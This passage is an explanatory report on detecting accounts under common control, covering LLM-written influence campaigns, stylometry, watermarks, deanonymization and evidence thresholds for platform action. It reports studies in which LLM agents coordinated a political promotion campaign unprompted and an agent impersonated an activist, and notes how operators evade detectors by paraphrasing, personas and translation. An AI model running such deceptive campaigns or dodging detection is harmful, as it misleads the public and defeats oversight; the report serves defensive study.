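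In the simulation, some channels that saw the campaign's posts in their feeds began to repeat its made-up story in their own posts. With the reworded campaign, 15 innocent channels did so in each of two runs. When nobody followed the campaign, none did. A detector that compares the meaning of posts cannot distinguish these channels from campaign members, because both publish the same claim within hours of each other. It flagged 11 of the 15 in each run.

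The detector flagged about 65 of the 120 innocent channels, so it would have flagged around eight of any fifteen. The extra three are suggestive at most. The reasoning behind them is still sound, and it implies that the more people a campaign convinces, the more innocent accounts look like part of it.

### Coordination that agents work out for themselves

Operators used to have to coordinate accounts themselves, by writing a schedule or telling staff which posts to share. AI agents may be able to coordinate without such instructions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, all played by language models. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, without being told how to do it.

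In the first of three versions, each agent knew only the goal. In the second, it also knew who its teammates were. In the third, the agents periodically reviewed their results and proposed tactics, and a separate agent turned the most popular proposals into a shared plan.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
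| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were increased coordination nearly as much as letting them plan together. Agents that knew their teammates but did not plan together said they re-shared posts to support a teammate or because other teammates had already done so. An investigator may therefore find no command channel or written plan.

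This is mildly good news for detection, because the agents behaved in the ways that the network method looks for, even though one of them proposed that each member cover a different aspect of the message to avoid repetition. But each version ran only three times, and the comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. All ten campaign agents backed one candidate, while the ordinary users were split evenly between supporters and opponents, so some of the gap in similarity would exist between any group of supporters and a mixed crowd.

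The results in the first column make common control harder to prove. Those ten agents did not know about each other, yet they re-shared the same posts far more than ordinary users did. One operator ran them all and gave them the same goal, but ten strangers who each told an agent to support the same candidate might produce much the same traces.

### History, position and the direction of influence

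Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that telling a campaign apart from the channels it has persuaded will require signals other than similar content. They suggest using an account's history, its position in the network over time and the direction in which influence flows, all of which researchers have started to study.

Ariyarathne et al. (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, compare how accounts' behaviour changes over time. They record each account's posts, re-shares, replies and pauses as a string of symbols, split the string into sessions at long breaks, and measure how much each session differs from the one before. Ordinary people's behaviour changes moderately, while accounts from one campaign tend to change in the same way as each other, perhaps because someone is giving them all new work at the same time. Across 32 campaigns, the method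 had an average F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, of 0.88, compared with 0.53 for looking for shared retweets and 0.76 for looking for synchronised activity. The older methods did better on a network of bots that used ChatGPT to write their posts, scoring 0.99 against 0.94, because those bots kept re-sharing the same things at the same times.

The 0.88 was measured under easy conditions. Half the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, and the software compared each account with already labelled accounts from the same campaign. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the innocent accounts. At those rates, among the 1,000 commenters on the flats, it would flag about 35 of the shopkeeper's forty accounts and more than 100 residents. This could help an investigator who has already confirmed some of an operator's accounts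 to find the rest, but it is much less useful before any are confirmed.

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied the actions of 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, and ignored what they wrote. Its best method scored 91.4% on a version of F1 using only an account's first three actions, against 74.2% for a method that read the text. The Russian accounts tended to open by starting several discussions in a row, while new users usually begin by replying to someone. The method picks out individual accounts that behave like a known operation, but does not link them to each other. The data end in 2018, and an AI agent that has no quota of new threads to fill might behave quite differently.

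Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, take a third approach. They first look for products whose ratings have shifted in a way that chance would not explain, ignoring who wrote the reviews, and then check which accounts keep turning up at such products. In tests with fake reviews added to real Amazon data, the AUC was 0.500 when each fake account appeared once, and rose to 0.797 as the same accounts wrote more of the fake reviews. The method is therefore no better than chance against accounts that an operator discards after one review, but it improves as the operator reuses accounts. Guo and colleagues note that a distorted rating does not by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility.

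Evidence is mixed on whether an account's position in a network helps to identify commonly run accounts. One variant that Silva and colleagues tested ranks accounts by how central they are in the network of similarities. It was clearly the best on one Iranian operation, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.63 for the method that did best overall, but the worst on another, with 0.22. Di Marco and colleagues instead use position to estimate how far coordinated accounts, once identified, could spread a message. In several state-backed campaigns, the coordinated accounts were as well placed to spread one as the most central users, but in the British election tweets they had little influence. A platform that finds more clusters than it can investigate could use such estimates to decide which to examine first.

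The direction of influence might distinguish a campaign's own channels from those it persuaded, since a persuaded channel should follow the campaign and rarely lead it. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (2026) uses convergent cross mapping, which tests whether one account's activity carries enough traces of another's to suggest that the second influenced the first. The paper reports an F1 of 87.3% on data that include the Russian accounts on Twitter.

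Influence between accounts is different from control over them. A devoted fan follows a celebrity's every post, but nobody else controls the fan's account. When the shopkeeper posts from two accounts in one evening, he causes the activity on both, and neither account influences the other. A test for influence could easily miss the shopkeeper's accounts and flag the fan's.

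## Telling from text whether accounts share an operator

If each of the shopkeeper's forty accounts posts one objection and never returns, there is almost no behaviour to compare. The council still has forty texts, and a clerk could ask four different questions about them:

| Question | Usual method | Innocent explanation for a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI write this? | Detector of machine text | A resident asked a chatbot for help |
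| Which model wrote it? | Fingerprint or watermark | Millions of people use that model |
| Did one writer produce both texts? | Stylometry | Someone has a harmless second account |
| Did both texts come from one operator? | Traces of shared instructions | Residents copied the same template |

An AI detector can't establish whether several accounts share an operator. A clerk who learns that a machine wrote all forty objections still doesn't know how many people sent them. The detector also wouldn't flag the objections if one shopkeeper had typed all forty himself.

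### Detecting machine-written text

The best detectors now make few mistakes on long, polished text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found near-zero false-positive rates when leading language models were used as detectors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human and 200 AI texts, including research abstracts, news articles and Reddit posts, and neither made an error. But with only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 14 of the 960 independent residents on the planning page.

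Detectors can do far worse on social media posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), five existing detectors had ROC-AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.70 on single posts, and 0.54 to 0.62 on an outside dataset. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested a detector built for social media on posts about disasters. The detector flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

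Detectors also differ in what they count as AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. Under their own definitions, the two could correctly give different labels to a resident's letter that a chatbot had lightly corrected.

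### Identifying the model

Text written by a model has recurring patterns of vocabulary, layout and phrasing. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) calls these patterns fingerprints when they are unintended and anyone can look for them without a secret key. Much of the fingerprint is in the word choice. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a classifier correctly identified which of five chat systems wrote a text 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% of the time after the researchers shuffled the words.

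In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of eight models had written an answer, using responses to 799 open-ended prompts. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the original answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 56% after a language model had paraphrased the answers and the researchers had removed formatting, punctuation and capitalization. With only 50 words of this altered text, it fell to between 22% and 27%.

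Accuracy also depended on the task. The classifier was right for 95% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, but for only 36% of those that rewrote a text supplied in the prompt. An operator who writes a draft and asks a model only to reword it, as the person behind the Kenyan tweets often did, may therefore produce text that is harder to trace to a model. The classifier also chose from a fixed list of eight models, whereas a real comment could come from a model outside that list.

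A watermark is a pattern deliberately added to a model's text. In one common design, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary in half before each word, and slightly favours one half. Ordinary prose of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. If a text of that length contains 140, someone with the key can be almost certain that the model wrote it. A 20-word comment with the same proportion would contain 14 favoured words instead of the expected 10, which happens by chance too often to be strong evidence.

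*One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that watermarks serve the model's owner and that an outsider cannot add one to the model. The council would need the provider's help to read a watermark, and would normally learn only which model wrote a comment. A provider that used a separate key for each customer could link the shopkeeper's forty comments to one customer account, but it could also trace every other customer's anonymous writing.

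### Comparing writers

Stylometry means inferring who wrote a text from measurable writing habits. The most useful habits are those an impostor would not think to copy. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife on a cruise and wrote emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

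Authorship verification tests whether two sets of texts have the same author. Some methods count short runs of characters. Others replace nouns, verbs and other topical words with grammatical labels, leaving only habits such as punctuation and the use of words like "of" and "which". Newer methods train a neural network on texts by known authors to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts by the same person have similar embeddings. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) measures a set of style features and gives them to a language model to guide its comparison.

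These methods work fairly well on human prose of a few hundred words. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) trained verification models on emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 people. The models were 88% to 91% accurate at judging whether two human texts had the same author. The texts averaged about 300 to 600 words.

Shared operators are much easier to detect when there is more text to compare. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) tested an embedding method called LUAR on blog posts averaging about 200 words. Its ROC-AUC was 0.76 for comparisons of single posts and 0.96 for comparisons of sets of five. An account that has posted one planning objection provides less text than even the single-post test.

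Researchers have been trying to link Wikipedia's sockpuppets by their writing since at least 2013, mostly using the short notes that editors attach to their changes. Early studies reported F1 scores of 73% and 82%, but they trained their software on several accounts from each operator. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) trained theirs on one account from each operator and tested whether it could recognise notes from that operator's other accounts, which is closer to a real investigation.

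Across 1,355 investigations, precision averaged 69% and recall 71%. About a third of the notes came from sockpuppets, so these figures imply that the software flagged roughly one innocent note in six, which would be far too many on a page where sockpuppets are rare. About a quarter of the notes were blank, which left the software with only an article title. In their 2017 study of news comments and other discussions, Kumar and colleagues could use the accounts' behaviour as well as their text.

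Raszewski and De Kock did not test their method on sockpuppet operators who use language models, and they warn that future operators may use these models to hide their writing style.

### One model behind many writers

A chatbot weakens the link between a person and the habits in their text. Sawant had the model Qwen 3 write posts on behalf of 50 real bloggers. In most versions of the test, he gave it samples or descriptions of their writing to imitate. He used LUAR to compare sets of five posts, and repeated part of the experiment with a second model, GLM-4.

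| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different bloggers | 0.626 |
| One blogger's own posts | 0.756 |
| Qwen 3 writing as two different bloggers | 0.858 |
| Qwen 3 writing as the same blogger | 0.932 |
| Qwen 3 and GLM-4 | 0.753 |

In human writing, a score of 0.75 suggests a single author, so an investigator using that standard would conclude that one person had written nearly everything Qwen 3 produced. Even texts from two different models were about as alike as one blogger's own posts. The 0.858 is especially hard to interpret because unrelated residents might each have asked the chatbot to sound like them, or the shopkeeper might have asked it to sound like forty residents.

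Texts drafted by a chatbot can still look alike after different people edit them by hand. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to write things like wedding vows and apology letters, some alone and some by editing an AI draft until it sounded like them. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited texts still resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled the same person's unaided writing. Participants nevertheless thought their edited texts represented their style as well as their unaided ones did. Forty honest residents could therefore send letters that software flags as suspiciously alike, even though each resident sincerely believes the letter is in their own voice.

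Accounts that share an operator can just as easily look unrelated, because the operator can give each persona a different voice. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that models have recognisable default styles but can also play many personas with different writing styles. *LLMpedia* (2026), which had models write encyclopedia articles as people with different politics, suggests that these differences are partly superficial. The personas shared few three-word phrases, but their use of common words such as "the" and "of" was almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, since all English prose relies on the same common words.

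When an investigator compares AI texts only with other texts from the same model, some stylistic differences between personas remain detectable. Within Qwen 3's output, LUAR distinguished which blogger the model was writing as, with a ROC-AUC of 0.918. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that AI agents on Moltbook were easier to tell apart than people on Reddit. They attribute this to a few agents with unusual styles that posted enormous amounts.

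But these tests distinguish between personas, and the investigator wants to know who operates them. If the shopkeeper gives the nurse and father personas different instructions, a more sensitive test will make them look even more like two people. Such a test would help mainly if he had reused the same instructions for several accounts.

### What a match is worth

Forensic scientists express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the match if one operator controls both accounts, divided by its probability if the accounts are independent. It updates the odds of common control:

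odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a clerk picks two accounts from a large comment page and puts the odds that one operator controls both at 1 to 1,000. This is realistic, since about one pair in 640 on the page with 1,000 commenters belonged to the shopkeeper. A verification model that is right 90% of the time, both for pairs that share an operator and for pairs that don't, has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If it reports a match, the odds rise only to about 1 to 110.

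Suppose the clerk has better software that reports a match for 50% of pairs under common control and 1% of random independent pairs, a ratio of 50. A match then raises the odds to 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%.

Then the clerk realises that both commenters use the same chatbot. The software reports a match for 25% of pairs of unrelated people who use that chatbot, so the ratio is 50% ÷ 25% = 2. The odds are now 2 to 1,000, or 1 to 500. The clerk had overstated the odds by a factor of 25 by comparing the pair with the wrong group of people.

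The lower figure assumes that the starting odds of 1 to 1,000 already account for the shared chatbot. Otherwise, sharing a chatbot is itself some evidence of a shared operator, and it is stronger evidence when fewer people use that chatbot. If one commenter in five uses it, two independent commenters will both use it one time in 25. A single operator who is no likelier than anyone else to choose it would use it for both accounts one time in five, so the shared chatbot multiplies the odds of a shared operator by five. If nine commenters in ten use it, the odds are multiplied by only 1.1.

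The clerk can estimate some of these numbers by asking the same chatbot for several hundred objections to the flats. If 30% of them mention ambulance access, two comments are at most about three times as likely to both mention it if one operator controls both accounts than if the accounts are separate. If none of 500 objections contains an unusual phrase that both comments share, the chatbot's true rate of using it is probably below 0.6%, and the shared phrase could be more than 150 times as likely under common control. The clerk would still have to check that the commenters hadn't both read the phrase in the local paper.

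### Traces of the operator

Style mostly reflects the model and the persona, so traces of the operator's instructions are better evidence that accounts share an operator. The accounts might use the same unusual list of talking points in the same order, repeat the same mistake about a building's height, or follow a template with only the names changed. Careless operators may also post part of the chatbot's reply that was meant only for them. A stray "Here is a friendlier version" shows only that someone used a chatbot, but "Here is objection 14 of 40, in the voice of a retired nurse" would show that someone had requested a batch of objections.

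A phrase repeated across accounts can come from the model rather than a shared operator. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, reports that GPT-5.2 repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" when analysing political statements. An investigator who found it in a dozen accounts might suspect a shared template, even if the accounts belonged to a dozen strangers who had used the same model for the same task. Dietrich also gave several models an identical role and concealed their names. A trained classifier still recognised their work almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.978 on statements it hadn't seen. A model's habits therefore persist under identical instructions, and an investigator has to separate them from the effects of the instructions.

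Account names can also suggest a shared operator. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for groups of three or more agents whose names differed only in a number or a common ending. These groups included 6,823 of 22,020 agents (31%). The largest had 167 agents called "coalition_node", which is hard to explain without a common source. Another had 125 agents called "Gpt", but many unrelated people could easily choose that name.

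The agents' topics may reveal less. *Form Without Function* (2026) compared Moltbook agents with their creators' accounts and found a topic overlap of only 1.9%, though most of the creators had empty profiles, so there was often little to compare. Investigators probably can't rely on a persona to share its operator's interests.

### Translation and imitation

Translation removes many of the habits that stylometry relies on, because the translator chooses the small words and the punctuation. A resident who writes a letter in Polish and has a chatbot translate it will submit a letter in the chatbot's style. An operator who publishes one argument in several languages produces texts with similar meanings but few similar phrases.

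Modarres and colleagues tested how far model fingerprints carry over from one language to another. They translated the prompts and let the models answer in each language. A classifier trained on English answers and tested on Persian or Chinese ones identified the right model only 15% to 17% of the time when it relied on grammar and vocabulary habits, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. With embeddings that represent meaning, accuracy rose to between 33% and 40%. These results concern models, so they don't show how well a human writer's style survives translation.

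An operator may also want a persona to sound like a particular real person. In one operation Anthropic described, an agent studied about 8,400 of an activist's posts. Experiments suggest that matching a person's style is harder than fooling their friends. Wang and colleagues gave models five samples of a person's writing and found that the models imitated the person's style better in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts. Adding more samples helped only a little.

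Zeng and Nini asked GPT-4o to rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of real people, using four kinds of prompt. Six verification methods mostly rejected the rewrites as not written by those people, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a single sentence. The rejections were clearest for tweets and weakest for emails. The methods seem to have rejected the rewrites partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than people do. Some of the methods may therefore have been detecting machine writing in general, and they might do worse if the real person also wrote with a chatbot.

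These results probably understate what a determined operator could do now. The experiments used older models, and neither involved training a model on a person's writing, which Sawant expects would be needed to close the gap. They also used far less material than the activist's 8,400 posts. His contacts could still have had the suspicious messages compared with posts he wrote before the operation began, which is the kind of comparison these verification methods are designed for.

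### The risk to honest pseudonyms

Software that links an operator's accounts can also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match accounts belonging to the same person. One model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, such as jobs, places and interests. Software then searched for the most similar profiles, and a stronger model chose one of them or gave no answer. The researchers set the method to name someone only when its confidence was very high, so that about 99% of its answers were right.

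| Accounts to match | Candidates | Share matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% |
| 5,000 Reddit users' older and newer comments | 10,000 | about a third |
| 9,781 Reddit users' film reviews in different forums | 9,781 | 2.8% |

An older method that compared fixed lists of attributes matched only 0.1% of the LinkedIn profiles. People who reveal more are easier to find. At 90% precision, the newer method matched 3.1% of Reddit users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

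The tests were easier than real cases in some ways. The Hacker News users had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they weren't trying to hide who they were, although the researchers removed those links for the test. Two halves of one Reddit account are also likely to be more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

Lermen and colleagues also estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of the method would still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on the method having made no errors on the roughly 5,000 test accounts without a match. A single error would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%. Zero errors in 5,000 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.06%, at which fewer than 2% of the reported matches would be correct.

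Lermen and colleagues link accounts mainly by what people say about themselves, and much less by writing style. This makes honest people's accounts easier to link than sockpuppets. The woman hiding from a violent former partner may mention the same illness, dog and home town from both of her accounts because they are true, whereas the nurse and father the shopkeeper invented have nothing in common. In a separate experiment, they had an agent search the web to identify the owners of profiles without names. This cost between $1 and $4 per profile, which a stalker could easily afford.

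Investigators can reduce this danger by comparing only accounts that took part in the same discussion or vote, where people were relying on them to be independent. Comparing fewer unrelated accounts also makes false matches less likely. The council has a reason to compare the objections on its planning page with each other, but it does not need to search Reddit for the people who wrote them.

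## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act

Suppose a forum has 100,000 accounts, 500 of which are under common control. A detector with 80% recall finds 400 of them. Whether the forum can act on the resulting list depends mostly on how many of the other 99,500 accounts the detector flags too. In their tests with planted Telegram campaigns, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that catching 80% of the campaign channels meant wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of real channels when the campaign posted four times a day. For a campaign that posted once a day in varied voices, the figure was 16.6%. Forum accounts are not Telegram channels, but the two rates illustrate the range:

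| False-positive rate | Controlled accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 400 | about 300 | 57% |
| 16.6% | 400 | about 16,500 | 2.4% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, a forum that banned every flagged account would ban three innocent accounts for every four guilty ones. To reach 95% precision, it could wrongly flag only 21 accounts, a rate of about 0.02%. A test on 195 channels can't confirm a rate that low. Because 0.3% of 195 is less than one channel, the true rate could easily be 1%, which would cut the precision to 29%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.02%, a tester would need to check about 15,000 innocent accounts and get no false flags.

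### Who bears the errors

The 16.6% is an average over groups with very different rates. The detector that compares meaning wrongly flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 16% of the pro-Russian ones, but none of the eight Israeli channels. But during the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran, the detector that compares wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and only 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. A platform that checked only one detector in one period could be quite wrong about which side it was treating unfairly.

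Both detectors often flagged aggregators. Local news sites that republish wire stories can be wrongly flagged too, as can fans who all post when a single comes out and activists who share a slogan. None of these groups hides its coordination. A platform could avoid some of these errors by removing wire-service text before comparing posts, and by comparing fans with other fans instead of the general public.

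Some real cases have partly gone wrong in this way. When Facebook removed fake pages in July 2018, it also disabled the event page for a protest against a white-nationalist rally in Washington. A page that Facebook had correctly identified as fake had created the event, but five genuine pages were co-hosting it and local activists were planning to march, so the removal disrupted a real protest.

In February 2020 Twitter suspended about 70 accounts that had posted matching messages in support of Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign. The campaign was paying hundreds of people to promote him, so the messages could match without one operator running all 70 accounts. Twitter said some account holders could return if they showed that they controlled their accounts. Paid posting may also break a platform's rules, but that is a separate charge and needs evidence of payment.

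### Two counts of the puppets on Moltbook

Researchers can disagree widely even when they study the same site. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coordination in 13.7% of the agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classed 66.1% as puppets. The two studies covered different periods, but they differed more in what they counted as a signal.

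| | The 13.7% count | The 66.1% count |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | Nine days to 5 February | January to March |
| Agents studied | 27,270 | 174,458 |
| At least one signal | 3,734 | 115,232 |
| Three or more signals | 20 | 32 |
| Signals | Identical text under different names; activity in the same ten-minute periods; numbered names; replies to oneself | Posts less than a second apart; near-identical posts; over 847 posts; more than ten agents in a thread within five seconds |

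Most of the higher figure comes from rapid posting. Lu and colleagues flagged 98,504 agents for sending at least three posts in a row less than a second apart, and 80,960 for duplicated content. They flagged only 437 agents with their other two signals combined.

Rapid posting shows automation, since nobody can type three posts in two seconds, but automation is expected on a site for AI agents. Rapid posting doesn't show common control, because the test checks each account's posting speed separately and doesn't compare accounts. It would flag a person whose single agent saves up posts and sends them in a batch, but miss someone running forty agents that each post once an hour.

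Duplication is more relevant, but Lu and colleagues' count included agents that repeated themselves. Unrelated agents on Moltbook also had reasons to sound alike. According to *Form Without Function*, an agent that joins the site schedules a task to fetch an instruction file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow it step by step. The site's instructions also suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped "your human" with. *The Moltbook Illusion* found the phrase "my human" and its variants in 17.2% of the content from the site's first days. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) found that 32.9% of early posts were duplicates in both title and body.

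Zhang and colleagues conclude that nearly one agent in seven belongs to a coordinated campaign, which seems too strong. Most of the signals they used compare accounts with each other, but one counts agents that reply to themselves. They found 1,183 of these, and people reply to themselves whenever they add an afterthought. The largest operation they report is also doubtful. In it, 136 agents posted the same command 2,411 times to create units of a cryptocurrency called CLAW. A command like that has to follow a fixed format, so 136 strangers who wanted the coins would have posted identical text.

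Lu and colleagues inspected 200 of their flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. They regard 66.1% as a lower bound because their method misses reworded copies. However, Moltbook has no list of who runs which agent, so an inspector could see that an account was automated or repetitive but not who was behind it. Lu and colleagues calibrated the signals on accounts they knew had one operator, which can show that such accounts trigger the signals but not that other accounts don't. So neither percentage is usable as an estimate of common control. A broad filter is still fine for what they wanted to know, which was whether removing suspicious agents would change the shape of the network.

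### How many people were behind the agents

The figure of 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents comes from the site's database, which Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found exposed at the end of January. Registering an agent took one automated request, and a person claimed the agent afterwards. Many of the 1.5 million may therefore never have had an owner, which would make the average of 88 agents per person too high.

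*The Moltbook Illusion* later counted the X accounts that people had linked to their agents. It found 18,651 by 10 February, 31% of which had no followers. The accounts without followers could be throwaways, or belong to people who joined X just to try Moltbook. According to *Form Without Function*, a person verified an agent by email and with a post on X. This shows that somebody held the X account, but one person could have held several.

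The number of people is therefore still unknown. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) could not tell which of 175,036 agents had a human typing for them. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported in March that Meta had agreed to buy the site. Meta could probably estimate the number of people better than outside researchers if Moltbook kept useful login records. According to eWeek's *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots*, Meta's internal description of the deal credited Moltbook with keeping agents tethered to human owners, though the tether is loose if it is an X account.

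### Working through a suspected group

*The Moltbook Illusion* concludes that one person ran four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, which together wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of all those collected up to 5 February. An investigator could test that claim in four steps.

1. State the best rival explanation.
2. Look for signals that have different causes.
3. Check whether the signals are really independent.
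4. Record how confident the finding is, and what would change it.

The main evidence is timing. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four accounts commented, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The study compared this with comments arriving at random, which doesn't rule out the rival explanation that four strangers had each written a program to watch for new posts. Those programs would also comment close together. On Moltbook the median wait for a first comment was only 16 seconds, according to Zhang and colleagues. A fairer comparison would use another fast commenter, such as ClaudeOpenBot, which wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours that same week. If its comments came as close to those of the four accounts as theirs did to each other, the 12-second gap would be weak evidence that one system ran all four. However, the four took about 12 minutes on average to reach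 a new post, which favours the study's conclusion because a race to comment first doesn't explain the gaps very well.

The text of each account's comments, however, was more varied than usual, and comments from different accounts in the group were about as dissimilar as comments from the same account. According to the study, this is evidence against a single operator, unless the operator varied the text on purpose. That is easy to do with a language model, so the text shouldn't change the estimate much in either direction.

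Votes are a better second signal, because a program can comment without voting. Of the site's four highest-scoring posts listed by Zhang and colleagues, SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan wrote three. All three posts were about AI agents gaining autonomy, and they scored between 585,886 and 730,708. Only about 27,000 agents appear in the data, so someone probably inflated the scores. That person is unlikely to have picked three of the group's four accounts by chance. However, the top score went to an account outside the group, and nothing shows that whoever cast the votes also wrote the comments.

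When investigators combine signals, the mistake they make most easily is to treat them as independent when they aren't. Suppose a signal flags 32 of the shopkeeper's 40 accounts on the planning page and 96 of the 960 residents, so a quarter of its flags are correct. A second signal has the same error rates. If the two have unrelated causes, both will flag about 26 of his accounts and 10 residents, and 72% of the accounts flagged by both will be his. But if both signals tend to flag people who post a lot, they may flag the same 96 residents. Requiring both would then leave 26 of his accounts and 96 residents, so only 21% of the flags would be correct, which is worse than using one signal alone.

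In the figures from Lu and colleagues, about 64,600 agents showed both rapid posting and duplication. If the two were unrelated, about 45,700 would have shown both. Common control might explain the excess, but so might a badly written program that sends the same post several times in a second. To tell which, an investigator would have to measure the overlap among agents that belong to different people, and nobody has a reliable list of those for Moltbook.

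Too little overlap between signals is also a reason for caution. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that the regularity of an agent's posting, its promotional content and its owner's X profile were almost unrelated, and interprets them as measuring different aspects of human involvement. That may be right, but then they can't corroborate each other, because signals that all pointed to the same hidden operators should coincide fairly often.

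An entry for the four accounts might give a 75% probability of common control based on the timing and the votes, note that the text doesn't help, and list the login records that could confirm or rule it out. It should assess separately whether a person or an agent was making the decisions. People write the configuration files that give Moltbook agents their beliefs and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains, but some leave much more to the agent than others. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that no single post can reveal who made the decisions, because a hidden instruction could have produced the same words. A reply that comes too soon after a surprising event for anyone to have ordered it suggests that the agent acted alone, but a slow reply doesn't show whether a person was involved.

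### Matching the action to the evidence

How confident a platform needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that an account is under common control, b the benefit of acting if it is, and h the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting does more good than harm when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, which means that

p > h ÷ (h + b)

The values in this table are only examples, and a platform would have to choose its own.

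| Action | Harm to an innocent account, compared with the benefit | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | One fiftieth | 2% |
| Limit its reach | Half | 33% |
| Ask for proof of a separate user | Equal | 50% |
| Label it publicly | Four times | 80% |
| Remove it | Twenty times | 95% |

Given these values, the forum could ask the roughly 700 accounts on its 57% list for proof, but not ban them. It would barely be justified in watching the accounts on its 2.4% list.

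Asking for proof also produces new evidence. Suppose 90% of the controlled accounts and 10% of the innocent ones fail to provide it. On the better list, 360 controlled accounts and 30 innocent ones fail, so precision rises from 57% to 92%. That would be enough for a label but not for removal. The worse list comes from a detector that flags a sixth of the public, so 1,650 innocent accounts fail along with the 360 controlled ones, and precision reaches only 18% even after the check.

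The harm varies from person to person. Someone who uses a pseudonym to hide from a violent former partner may give up her account sooner than identify herself, so a request for proof could harm her as much as a ban. Other users may remember that a person was labeled a fake even after the platform withdraws the label. People can't contest a limit on their reach if they don't know about it, though limiting reach seems milder than the other measures.

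A platform can sometimes act without deciding whether the same system controls several accounts. On Moltbook, the account EnronEnjoyer wrote 46,074 comments, nearly all on one day, or about one every two seconds. Moltbook could have capped comments per account without knowing who ran this one, and an innocent owner would have lost very little. Caps also seem to work on agents. *Form Without Function* found that agents changed their behaviour immediately when Moltbook introduced rate limits, but ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until it became a step in their checklist.

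A finding about a group of accounts shouldn't automatically decide the case of every account in it. If 36 of the 40 accounts in a cluster belong to the shopkeeper, the other four may belong to residents he persuaded. The council could discount the 36 and write to the other four.

### Appeals and audits

An appeal is useful only if the person knows what the platform decided and roughly why. A notice that cites only "coordinated behaviour" is too vague to answer, but if it states that "your account and eleven others posted the same text within a minute", a member of a residents' association can produce the email that asked them all to post it. A different person from the one who made the decision should review the appeal, and should have the original evidence, including any evidence against the decision.

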